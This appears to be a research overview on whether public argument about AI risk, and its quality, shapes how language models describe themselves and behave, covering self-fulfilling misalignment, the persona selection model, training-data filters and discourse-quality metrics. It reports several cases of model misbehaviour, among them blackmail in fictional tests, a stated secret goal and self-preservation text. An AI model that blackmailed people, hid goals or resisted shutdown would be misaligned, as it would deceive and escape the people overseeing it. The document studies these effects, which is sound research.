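# How the quality of public argument about AI risk shapes what models learn about themselves

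## What is the claim, and how would public argument reach a model's view of itself?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. That text includes a long public argument about whether advanced AI systems would deceive people, resist shutdown or take control. Novelists, researchers, journalists and forum users all take part, some with much more care than others. Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, have begun to ask whether this argument teaches models how an AI is supposed to behave. The quality of the argument may also matter, not just its message. If so, a model that learned from careful debate would describe itself, and reason about AI risk, differently from one that learned from careless debate, even if both debates reached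 the same conclusions.

Either effect requires four steps. People argue about AI in public, their text enters the training data, the model forms expectations about AI systems from that text, and it then applies those expectations when it speaks or acts as an AI. Any step can fail. For instance, a filter may discard the forum pages, or later training may overwrite the expectations.

"Expectation" here means that the model assigns a higher probability to some continuations of a text than to others. A model's "view of itself" means what it writes about itself and the internal states that produce that writing. Neither term implies that the model is conscious.

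### From web text to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a vast body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model continuing a web forum discussion has to simulate the participants, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions. They call such a simulated character a persona. Personas can be based on real people, fictional characters, or AI systems, real or imagined.

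Developers may then add midtraining, a shorter stage that keeps the same prediction task but uses selected, higher-quality text. These stages produce a base model, which can continue almost any document but hasn't yet been trained to be helpful. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant using example dialogues, preference training and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely.

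A base model can already play an assistant to some degree. Suppose a developer gives it the start of a document in which an engineer tells "an AI assistant" that the company will shut it down tonight, and the document breaks off where the assistant's reply should begin. The base model produces a likely next passage. The assistant may plead or start to plot if the documents the model has seen with similar openings were mostly thrillers, or offer to save the engineer's files if they were mostly software manuals. Both continuations are possible, and the result can vary from run to run. A base model's alignment prior for a persona is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour it predicts for that persona.

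The surrounding text can shift that spread without further training. Marks and colleagues cite an early method from 2021, in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation.

### Learning without a reminder

The sample conversations work because they are in the model's context while it writes. Arguments about AI on the web are not in that context, so they can affect an assistant months later only if the model retains something from training and uses it unprompted. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, or out-of-context reasoning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) traces the term to 2023 work by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, and defines it as the ability to recall facts from training that are absent from the current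 context.

The standard illustration is a fictional chatbot called Pangolin. Berglund's group trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Pangolin makes the idea plausible for AI discourse, but the two cases differ in important ways. The Pangolin statements concerned one named system, they all agreed, and the researchers repeated them on purpose. Public argument about AI concerns a whole class of systems, is full of contradictions, and makes up a small share of the training text. The model must also connect that class to the character it is playing. This is probably the easiest step because, as Marks and colleagues observe, one of the first things post-training establishes about the assistant is that it is an AI.

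### Turner's hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment

*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) gave the worry its current name in March 2025. TurnTrout is the forum name of Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training on text about misaligned AI makes a model less aligned. If it is right, a blog post predicting that powerful models will have bad goals would make such goals more likely in models trained on it. Turner asked for a dataset to measure the effect in existing models, then small-scale comparisons of remedies, and then large-scale trials at an AI company if the earlier results warranted them.

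The evidence at the time was suggestive and indirect. Some came from influence functions, which estimate which training documents contributed most to a given output. For a passage in which an AI expressed a wish to stay functional, they picked out a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Replying to Turner's post on the forum LessWrong, Bronson Schoen objected that the second most influential document didn't involve AI at all, but described an exhausted man, dying of thirst, who faces a snake. If a model can pick up self-preservation from stories about people, removing the stories about computers will not remove it. The objection weakens HAL as evidence for an effect specific to AI discourse, but not the broader point that narratives in the training text shape what an assistant says. Another commenter pointed to an Anthropic study, *Training on Documents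 About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (reward hacking means gaming the score for a task instead of doing the task). This study is closer to the hypothesis, but it gave an already trained model further training on a concentrated set of documents. Turner wanted to know whether the effect would survive when such text was spread thinly through pretraining.

Another objection is that any effect might not last. The LessWrong user Raemon argued that a sufficiently capable system would rediscover deception even if its developers had left it out of the training data. Turner replied that this confuses knowledge with inclination. A model may well learn that deception exists, but the hypothesis is that reading "AI deceives" many times strengthens its tendency to deceive. Similarly, a model trained on more mathematics than code still learns about code. Turner's reply answers the objection for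 current systems. But Raemon was mainly concerned with systems that have improved themselves through many rounds of further training, and an inclination from early reading may have little effect on those.

A more direct case emerged later in 2025. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that an early version of the model referred to "Jones Foods", an invented chicken company from scenarios in one of Anthropic's own papers on AI deception. The name leaves little doubt that the published research influenced the model's output. But Anthropic attributed the problem to transcripts of a deceptive AI in action, which give a model a role to imitate, and a forum argument about deception is a different kind of text.

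Turner called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's December 2025 article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thought the mechanism was likely real. He noted that the misbehaviour researchers now find in models closely matches what people had predicted online, and suggested several possible reasons. The writers may have been right, researchers may look only for the failures they already expect, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour. A science fiction writer who commented on the article favoured the first explanation, arguing that staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any goal, so a capable system would pursue them even if it had never read fiction. All three explanations would produce the same match, so observing it cannot show which is correct. Testing them requires an experiment that changes the text and holds everything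 else fixed. *Alignment Pretraining* did this in 2026, in the first controlled study of the hypothesis, and its results were in the direction Turner had proposed.

### The persona selection model

Turner's hypothesis needs an explanation of why descriptions of AI in general would affect one particular assistant. Marks and two colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offered one in February 2026, drawing on others' earlier ideas. They propose that a model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

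The fuller statement of the persona selection model puts this in terms of probability. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over possible Assistants: helpful ones, rude ones, manipulative ones. Each post-training example, made up of an input *x* and a desired output *y*, then serves as evidence about which of them is the right one. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, persona) × P(persona).

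These invented numbers show the effect of the last term. Suppose a base model assigns an 80% probability to a helpful Assistant and 20% to a manipulative one, and a training example contains a reply that the helpful character would give half the time and the manipulative one a tenth of the time. That example raises the probability of the helpful character to about 95%. If the base model had started at 50% for each, perhaps because its training data contained more stories about scheming machines, the probability would rise to only about 83%. More examples like this would soon close the gap. But many examples don't distinguish between the two characters. A manipulative assistant has every reason to answer a cooking question well, and if both characters would give the same answer equally often, the example leaves the odds set by pretraining unchanged.

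If this picture is right, text about AI should matter most in situations that post-training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests that gave them tools and a goal. Nearly all of the relevant safety training was ordinary chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

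Marks and colleagues give a small example of the same borrowing. They wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. The paperclip-maximising machine is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that answer. They recommend adding better AI role models to the training data. They also note that records of earlier chatbots now enter pretraining, so debate and fiction compete with a growing body of text in which real assistants mostly do as people ask.

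Proponents of the persona selection model acknowledge its limits. It does not require a single coherent Assistant across all contexts, and it allows post-training to teach new abilities. Marks and colleagues consider the strict view, that post-training only changes the odds among existing personas, somewhat too strong for the evidence. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave. It expresses less confidence about whether post-training also gives a system goals of its own, separate from any character it plays, and whether the account will remain useful as post-training grows longer and more intensive. Views on the first question range from the "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask, to a neutral operating system on which the character runs. This question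 matters for AI discourse because better role models would improve the character, but if something else controls the system, they might not change it.

Later evidence is mixed. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models already encode emotion as detectably as their post-trained versions, which supports the claim that post-training reuses what pretraining built. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants took on traits from stories that contained only human characters, and more readily from characters who resembled the assistants. Such stories do not directly describe the Assistant's persona, so simply updating beliefs about that persona does not obviously explain the transfer.

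### Three outcomes, and two properties of a debate

Claims about a model's "view of itself" tend to run together three outcomes that need separate measurement.

- Self-description is what a model says about its own nature, values or likely behaviour.
- Risk reasoning is the set of premises and inferences it uses when it argues about the dangers of AI.
- Behaviour is what it does when it has a task, tools and perhaps an opportunity to cheat.

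A model's self-description, its behaviour and its reasoning about AI risk need not match. The self-description can be plainly false, as when a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. In the paperclip example, the model stated a sinister goal in its reasoning and then gave the user a harmless answer. Developers worry more about the opposite mismatch. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise the document setting out its intended values without internalising it. Such a model would describe itself as having good values but not act on them. A model could also make a strong case that future AI systems will seek power without applying it to itself or acting on it. Another could behave impeccably but argue about the subject in slogans.

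The debate's message and its deliberative quality are just as easy to confuse. The message is what contributors claim about AI, for example that advanced systems will turn on people or that they will remain tools. Deliberative quality is how far contributors give reasons, show respect and answer what others have said, and political scientists have ways of scoring it. People can argue for any message well or badly. One forum user may write that AI will kill everyone and that only idiots doubt it. Another may reach the same conclusion by explaining how a system could come to resist correction, and then reply to the best objection. Reassuring posts vary in the same way.

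Turner himself distinguished the message of writing about AI risk from its quality in the discussion under his post. Daniel Kokotajlo had asked him to make clear that people should stay free to discuss how AI might go wrong, and that the place to intervene was in the AIs. Turner added a notice to that effect. He also said that much speculation about doom is misleading and low-quality, and that the world would be better without it, but he called this a separate reason from the one under discussion. His hypothesis concerns the message, so it applies to a rigorous paper predicting misaligned AI as much as to a rant.

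The quality of argument could still matter, though this is an inference from the persona account. A forum thread about AI contains two kinds of character, the AI systems under discussion and the people arguing about them. The thread's message gives the AI systems their traits, while the way people argue shows some of them weighing evidence and conceding points and others sneering. A model that predicts the thread has to learn both kinds of character. When someone later asks it how dangerous AI is, it must answer both as an AI and as a participant in the debate, so the human participants' habits could shape its reasoning even if their conclusions had no effect on its conduct. If so, quality should most clearly affect how the model reasons about risk, less certainly how it describes itself, and least certainly how it behaves. Testing this would require sets of documents with the same message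 but different quality, because comparing careful warnings with careless reassurances would vary both at once.

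## How does forum argument get into training data, and what do the filters keep?

The way people argue about AI can influence a model only if their posts survive the preparation of its training data. Developers discard most of the web text they collect, and few of their rules for doing so concern the quality of reasoning. In a hypothetical thread, someone posts a 2,000-word essay arguing that advanced AI systems will resist correction. The first reply says that only an idiot could believe this, and several people agree with the essay in a sentence or two. Four levels down, a commenter grants one of the essay's premises and explains in 300 words why the conclusion doesn't follow. That comment may be the best contribution in the thread, but some methods of building a training corpus would probably leave it out.

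Frontier laboratories do not publish their training mixtures, so outsiders cannot trace a forum thread into Claude or ChatGPT. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) noted that the developers of proprietary models disclosed little or nothing about their data, not even its size. Open corpora give the best available view because their makers publish their filtering rules and usually the text. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a detailed recent account of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and its 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data.

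### From web page to document

Most open corpora start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Olmo 3 team took 252.6 billion documents from 104 of its releases, up to the end of 2024. Software then extracts the readable text from each page's code and discards menus and other clutter. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, found that two stricter extractors raised their core benchmark score by at least 2.5 points over the text that Common Crawl supplies. On a forum page, the extractor may also discard the comments as clutter and keep only the post.

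Next, developers filter pages with simple rules. The Olmo 3 team removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or heavy repetition, and pages not in English. These and a few similar rules cut the collection by 84.6%. A thread in ordinary prose should pass most of them, unless it is extremely long. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites. One widely used set of rules removed 19% of the pages from a cluster of blog-like sites and 47% from a cluster about women's fashion.

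The team then removed duplicates in three passes. The first removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining documents, and the second removed near-copies, which made up 23% of what was left. The third removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words), keeping at least one copy of each. This last pass could damage an argument, because careful commenters often quote a paragraph before answering it, and if the quotation is long enough, the pass may delete it and leave the answer.

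### Reddit, then and now

The 2024 Dolma corpus includes text from Reddit's forums. Soldaini and colleagues collected 378 million posts and comments, dating from December 2005 to March 2023. They dropped comments shorter than 500 characters, opening posts shorter than 400, and anything longer than 40,000. They also dropped comments with fewer than three net upvotes and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit communities.

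They set the vote threshold because low scores are more common among comments deep in a conversation and among content likely to lead to emotionally charged exchanges. The threshold removes hostile comments, but it also removes comments like the careful rebuttal in the imagined thread, which few readers may ever scroll down to.

The team also tested three ways to turn a branching thread into documents: joining comments into dialogues, keeping whole threads together, and treating every post and comment as a separate document. Small test models did best with the separate documents, perhaps because the joined versions contained artificial formatting, so comments entered the corpus apart from the posts they answered. This loses an important part of deliberative quality, which is how people respond to what others have said. A model can still learn from an isolated comment what a polite or well-reasoned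 reply looks like, but not whether the reply was fair to the other person.

The more recent Olmo 3 has no separate Reddit portion in its pretraining data, though web pages can still include forum threads. For midtraining, its developers chose academically relevant Reddit communities and had GPT-4o mini rewrite pairs of posts and comments as multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of the midtraining tokens. This rewriting may preserve the facts in a discussion, but it would lose most of the disagreement and tone.

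### What a quality classifier measures

Rules like these remove spam and broken pages. Many developers then score the remaining pages with a classifier, a small model trained to distinguish a set of good examples from ordinary web text. Li and colleagues trained an influential one in 2024. Its roughly 200,000 good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written answers to instructions, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The bad examples were a random sample of web pages. The researchers kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest.

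They chose these examples because the resulting models did best on tests. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 on the core benchmarks, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. Human judgments of quality had only limited value for picking training data. "Quality" here therefore means usefulness for tests of knowledge, language understanding and common sense, so a badly argued page can still count as high quality.

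The Olmo 3 team kept this approach and added two collections of chatbot conversations to the good examples. They sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers instead of using a single cutoff. They used many small trial models to find the best mix of topics, which greatly raised the share of science and software pages. An AI risk thread would probably gain from this if the topic classifier filed it under science and technology, and might lose if it was filed under politics. Within a topic, the best pages could appear up to seven times, while in the team's example the lowest-scoring 40% were left out.

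Later developers also inherit these choices. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models that run on users' devices, describes a corpus that combines the Olmo 3 web data with two older collections and keeps the quality filters of all three.

A common explanation is that a classifier of this kind selects text that resembles its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, showed that this is incomplete. An ideal classifier gives a document *x* the score

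s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where the two terms are the probability of the document among the good examples and among ordinary web pages. Some invented numbers show the consequence. A document with a probability of 8 in a million among the good examples and 4 in a million on the web scores 0.67. A document with probabilities of 2 and 0.2 in a million scores 0.91, although it is less typical of the good examples, because it is so unlike ordinary web text. In their experiments, stricter filtering generally improved models' test results but often made them worse at predicting the good examples themselves. They concluded that the scores reflect something close to similarity of style or subject.

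The formula has no term for whether an argument is sound. Li and colleagues' best classifier used only words and pairs of neighbouring words, so shuffling an essay's paragraphs would ruin its reasoning but hardly change its score.

Experiments with other classifiers support this reading. FineWeb-Edu, a popular corpus of educational pages, relies on a small classifier that imitates a larger model's ratings of educational value from 0 to 5. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas they examined. About 6 or 7% of the pages would have moved from rejection to acceptance. Some of the increase may be deserved, because rewording can also make a page clearer.

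The closest test of whether filters reward substance is an older study by Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which took books, Wikipedia and popular web pages as its examples of good text. The rebuilt filter gave similar scores to news from reliable and unreliable outlets, and higher scores to high school newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas. Among 10,000 student opinion pieces, each doubling in length was associated with a score 9 percentage points higher, and the use of "I", "we" or "you" with a score 5 points lower. Current classifiers use different examples and may not share these exact preferences. But a penalty on those pronouns would count against debate, because it is hard to concede a point to someone without using them.

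The good examples also favour some kinds of text over others. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes a test in which researchers hid 35 benchmark questions in a large web corpus and checked how highly four classifiers ranked them. The results suggested that a classifier's training strongly affects how much of this material it keeps, and that a focus on education may favour exam-style text. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that the filter from *DataComp-LM* kept too little text about programming, a subject far from its good examples. The filter could also keep too little forum debate, although its good examples include some forum writing from r/ExplainLikeImFive.

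### What probably happens to the thread

These studies tested school newspapers, news articles and general web pages, so their application to an AI risk debate is an inference.

Dolma's Reddit rules would have removed the one-line insult because it is far too short. On an independent forum, the length rule applies to the whole page, so the same insult would survive as one line on a long page. A toxicity filter might remove it. Soldaini and colleagues deleted individual sentences from their web data when classifiers scored them above a threshold for hateful or sexual content. A strict threshold would have removed about a third of the text, so they chose a permissive one that removed 5.5 to 7.3%, and calling someone an idiot might well get past it.

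The long essay is the most likely to be kept. It meets any minimum length, reads like an explanation, and can avoid the word "you". The filters do not penalise it for ignoring objections. If it scores near the top of its topic, a scheme like Olmo 3's could include it several times in pretraining, and might use it again in midtraining, where 22.5% of the tokens came from high-scoring web pages.

Whether the rebuttal gets into training data depends mostly on the site. On Reddit it would have met the length rule, but it would also have needed three votes from the few people who read that far, and even then it would have been kept without the essay it answered. On an independent forum, filters probably keep or drop the whole page, and the result may depend on the opening essay. The FineWeb-Edu classifier can process only 512 tokens at a time, or about 400 words. If a developer gives it the whole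 thread without splitting it, the score depends only on the start of the essay, not on the comments.

Overall, the filters probably favour one person's sustained case over an exchange between people. How strongly they do so depends on how many threads enter the training data as whole pages, since those keep insults and rebuttals together.

### How much of a corpus is a forum?

LessWrong, where Turner published his hypothesis, is one of the main forums for arguments about AI risk. A crawl from May 2026 holds 45,933 posts, with an average of 1,324 words, and 906,338 comments, with an average of 106 words. Dolma's Reddit portion had 89 billion tokens for 72 billion words, or about 1.24 tokens per word. Applying that ratio to LessWrong gives a rough size:

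- Posts: 45,933 × 1,324 ≈ 60.8 million words
- Comments: 906,338 × 106 ≈ 96.1 million words
- Total: 156.9 million words × 1.24 ≈ 195 million tokens
- Share of a 500-billion-token corpus: 195 million ÷ 500 billion ≈ 0.04%

That is about one token in 2,600, if a corpus included all of LessWrong exactly once. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, it would be about one in 30,000. The share for LessWrong's AI debate is smaller still, because much of the site covers other subjects and the filters would remove some of the text. Repeating every page seven times would raise the first figure to only about 0.27%.

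Comments contain about 61% of the words on LessWrong, so losing them would remove most of the site's text and nearly all of its back-and-forth. The median comment has only 60 words, well below the 500-character minimum in Dolma's Reddit rules. If a developer applied those rules to LessWrong, more than half of its comments would fail on length alone.

Reddit is much larger than the specialist forums, at 2.9% of Dolma's tokens, but only a small part of it is probably about AI. Text that mentions AI is also far more common than debate about its dangers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a keyword blocklist flagged 9.3% of the corpus as AI-related. Specialist forums can therefore supply only a small part of a model's training text about AI, unless a developer deliberately raises their share.

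### Which sites still admit crawlers

All of this assumes that a crawler may copy the page. Site owners can refuse by using a file called robots.txt to state what crawlers may collect. Compliance is voluntary, though earlier studies found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites. By September 2025, 10.6% of them fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, as did about a quarter of the top thousand.

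Among news outlets, 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Politically neutral outlets blocked it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%). Between 2020 and 2025, the share of text from sites with strongly partisan audiences in FineWeb, a large filtered version of Common Crawl, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the rise, and their categories concern party politics, not views about AI. A more partisan corpus is also not necessarily worse argued. Still, if careful publishers of AI coverage withdraw and careless ones stay, the average quality of argument in the corpus will fall even though nobody has changed how they argue.

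The *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while blocking others, so OpenAI may train on reporting that its competitors and the open corpora lack. Many sites also forbid collection in their terms of service, which crawlers do not read. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an estimate that such terms restrict 45% of C4, another popular web corpus, while robots.txt restricts only 5%.

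People may also be using chatbots to write more of their forum posts. If so, new models will partly learn to argue from older ones. Dolma's Reddit data ends four months after ChatGPT's release, so chatbots can have written very little of it, but more recent crawls could contain more of their writing.

A quality classifier may not detect any of these changes. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb that came from news sources with high factual ratings fell by about two-fifths. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on samples of FineWeb from different years and found that the share of text that passed its threshold rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. They had expected that the loss of good sources might lower the scores.

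## How can the quality of an argument be measured?

Researchers studying how well people argue about AI need tools other than the classifiers that choose pretraining text, because those classifiers do not check whether an argument is coherent. Political scientists have a 2003 scheme for scoring speeches, and computer scientists have since automated versions of it. Other programs separate a text into its conclusions and the reasons for them.

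### Five properties of a debate

Someone who calls a debate "bad" may mean that the reasoning is weak, that people are rude, that opinion has split into opposed camps, that too many people take the wrong side, or that their claims are false. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists poor argument, incivility and polarization as separate problems of online discussion. Stance (the side a person takes) and truth are also distinct from these three.

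Suppose a commenter writes that an AI system would resist being switched off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. Adding "you idiot" makes the comment ruder without changing the reasoning. Deleting the "because" clause removes the reasoning but keeps the tone and stance. Another commenter could argue just as politely and carefully for the opposite stance, that the system would not resist because its developers had trained it to accept correction.

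Whether an argument's claims are true can also vary independently of how well it is reasoned. Someone might argue that cutting the power to one building in Virginia would stop every chatbot in the world, because they all run on one computer there. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is false. A person can also reach a true conclusion through bad reasoning, such as by relying on a horoscope.

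Polarization is different because it is a property of a group rather than of a single comment. How courteous and careful people are does not determine whether they all agree or divide evenly into two camps.

### The Discourse Quality Index

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) presents the Discourse Quality Index, or DQI, which was designed for parliamentary debates. The index is based on the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his view, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, including side effects. Nobody can impose that acceptance, so people have to reach it by giving reasons and criticising them.

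Habermas's rules for discussion let everyone take part and require speakers to justify what they assert, consider the common good, treat others with respect and try to reach agreement. He also required sincerity, but Steenbergen and his co-authors left it out of their measure because a coder cannot tell whether a speaker means what he says.

A coder reads one speech at a time and uses seven categories to score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done.

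| Category | Scale |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1: normal participation |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no clear link to the demand; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more |
| Content of justification | 0: a group's interests; 1: neutral; 2a: the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: help for the least advantaged |
| Respect for the groups a demand would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: neutral; 2: at least one positive statement |
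| Respect for other people's demands | 0: negative; 1: neutral; 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions but disparages them; 2: neutral; 3: values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs to another agenda; 2: offers a compromise on the current agenda |

The researchers tried the scheme on a 1998 debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons. One member wanted separate taxation for men and women, arguing that it gives women the courage to leave an abusive household. That is one complete justification and earns a 2. Another asked the government to keep supporting an equality programme in Wales and gave no reason, which earns a 0. The coder judges only whether the inference is complete, so even a coder who doubts that tax rules affect courage must award the 2.

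Two of the researchers scored the 56 relevant speeches separately and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. Some of that agreement was easy to reach, because no speaker complained of an interruption and none offered a compromise. They agreed 73% of the time on the level of justification. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.62 for that category.

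The simplest overall score is the sum of the category scores, but a single total can hide differences between them. In the nine speeches for which the coders could compare five components, speakers who did well on four of them tended to do worse on the fifth, respect for their opponents' demands, though nine speeches is a very small sample.

### AQuA, a score for online comments

Hand coding is slow. In *AQuA*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024) automated a related approach for online comments. They trained 20 small add-on modules for a language model, each of which predicts one feature of a comment on a scale from 0 to 3. The features include justification, proposed solutions, references to other users, insults, sarcasm and personal stories. For training, they used about 13,000 German comments that trained coders had scored.

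To decide how much each feature should count, the team turned to ordinary readers. Nine of them judged each of 1,742 comments, and a majority vote settled whether it enriched the discussion. The weight of a feature, w_k, is the correlation between the coders' scores for that feature and the readers' verdicts. With f_k(x) as the predicted score of comment *x* on feature *k*, the raw score is

s(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w₂₀f₂₀(x),

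and a rescaling puts it between 0 and 5:

AQuA(x) = 5 × (s(x) − s_min) / (s_max − s_min).

The lowest possible raw score, s_min, is about −1.67 and the highest, s_max, about 4.99.

Some of the weights have odd consequences. Full marks for a proposed solution add 0.89 points to the final score, and full marks for justification add 0.65. The most blatant insult subtracts only 0.13, but insults were rare in the comments used to set the weights, so their effect is hard to estimate. Fully engaging with what someone else has said lowers the score by 0.06, although answering others is central to deliberation. The weight for references to other users' personal characteristics is even less reliable. It is the third-largest positive weight, which surprised Behrendt's team, but only one of the 178 comments labelled for that feature contained such a reference.

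The score carries over to other material to some extent. On 1,121 comments about news articles, a cutoff of 2.3 separated constructive comments from the rest with an F1 score of 0.82. (F1 combines the share of a program's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on those same comments, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. They also scored speeches from Europolis, an organised discussion among European citizens. The three lowest scores went to short questions, including one from a participant who had lost track of the topic, though a question like that can be very useful to a discussion.

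*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) applied AQuA to 1,320 discussions among language models. Their scores averaged 2.94, compared with 2.98 for the people in Europolis, and varied much less. The paper counts this as procedural competence, which is only one part of its standard for deliberation. A corpus of machine-written debate could therefore match human debate on AQuA and still be worse in ways it does not measure.

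### Taking an argument apart

Argument mining extracts an argument's conclusions, its premises and the links between them, which a score does not show. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests for language models, sets out the four usual steps in order, and a full analysis adds a fifth.

1. Find the argumentative units, the stretches of text that do some work in an argument, and set aside greetings and digressions.
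2. Label each unit as a conclusion or a premise. Many researchers call the conclusion a claim, which *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (2026) defines as a statement of a position that people can support or contest. A premise gives evidence or reasoning for or against it.
3. Decide which units have a link between them.
4. Label each link as support or attack.
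5. Recover the premises that the writer left out.

The last step matters because people rarely state everything they rely on, but it is difficult because a program has to infer the writer's assumptions. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5.2, lists unstated premises and the subtle differences between support, attack and neutrality among the reasons arguments are harder for models than tasks with clear rules. Researchers have also used this kind of extraction on interviews about AI risk.

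Programs that analyse arguments do some steps much better than others. In the German part of *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a dataset in Switzerland's national languages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 0.70 for premises but only 0.42 for conclusions. SwissBERT, which the researchers trained for the task, reached 0.91 and 0.78. Both had trouble linking the units. *Compact Prompting*, by contrast, describes labelling links as fairly well solved and finding the units as the bigger problem. The papers may disagree because their tasks differ. Deciding whether one given sentence supports another is easier than picking the right partner from a whole text, and *Swiss4Arg* gives credit only if both the partner and the type of link are correct.

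Even a perfect map leaves open whether the argument is any good. Most researchers judge that with a taxonomy from 2017 by Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues, which has three main dimensions. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the definitions:

- Logical quality, or cogency: the premises are acceptable, they bear on the conclusion, and together they are enough to support it.
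- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness: the argument can persuade its audience, through the speaker's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a suitable tone and good arrangement.
- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness: the argument helps to resolve the disagreement.

A rousing speech to people who already agree may be very effective without resolving anything. The DQI covers much of the dialectical dimension but only part of the logical one, because coders check whether the reasoning is complete but not whether the premises are acceptable.

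People also find these judgments hard. In the data used in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), three experts scored 304 posts on 15 dimensions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) attributes much of this kind of disagreement to differences in readers' experiences and values. Length may also influence ratings, since *Learning From Revisions* (2021) cites an earlier finding that people tend to rate longer arguments higher.

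### Two comments with the same stance

Suppose members of a forum are discussing a proposal that developers should test whether an AI system accepts shutdown before they release it. One member objects that the tests would waste money, because a program has no survival instinct and so would not resist. Two others think that a capable system would resist, and they want the tests.

The poor comment is short:

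> Obviously it would resist. Only an idiot thinks it needs a survival instinct for that. Make the labs test it before release.

The good comment takes the same side:

> A capable system would resist being turned off, because it couldn't then finish its task. You're right that it has no survival instinct, but any goal gives it this reason to resist. Testing would catch the problem before release, and a failure after release would cost the whole country far more than the tests. Cost is still a fair worry, so the rule could cover only systems that act without supervision.

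Here is one way to score them on the DQI, counting an appeal to the common good as 2.

| Category | Poor comment | Good comment | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Content of justification | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Respect for groups | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Respect for demands | 0 | 2 | 2 |
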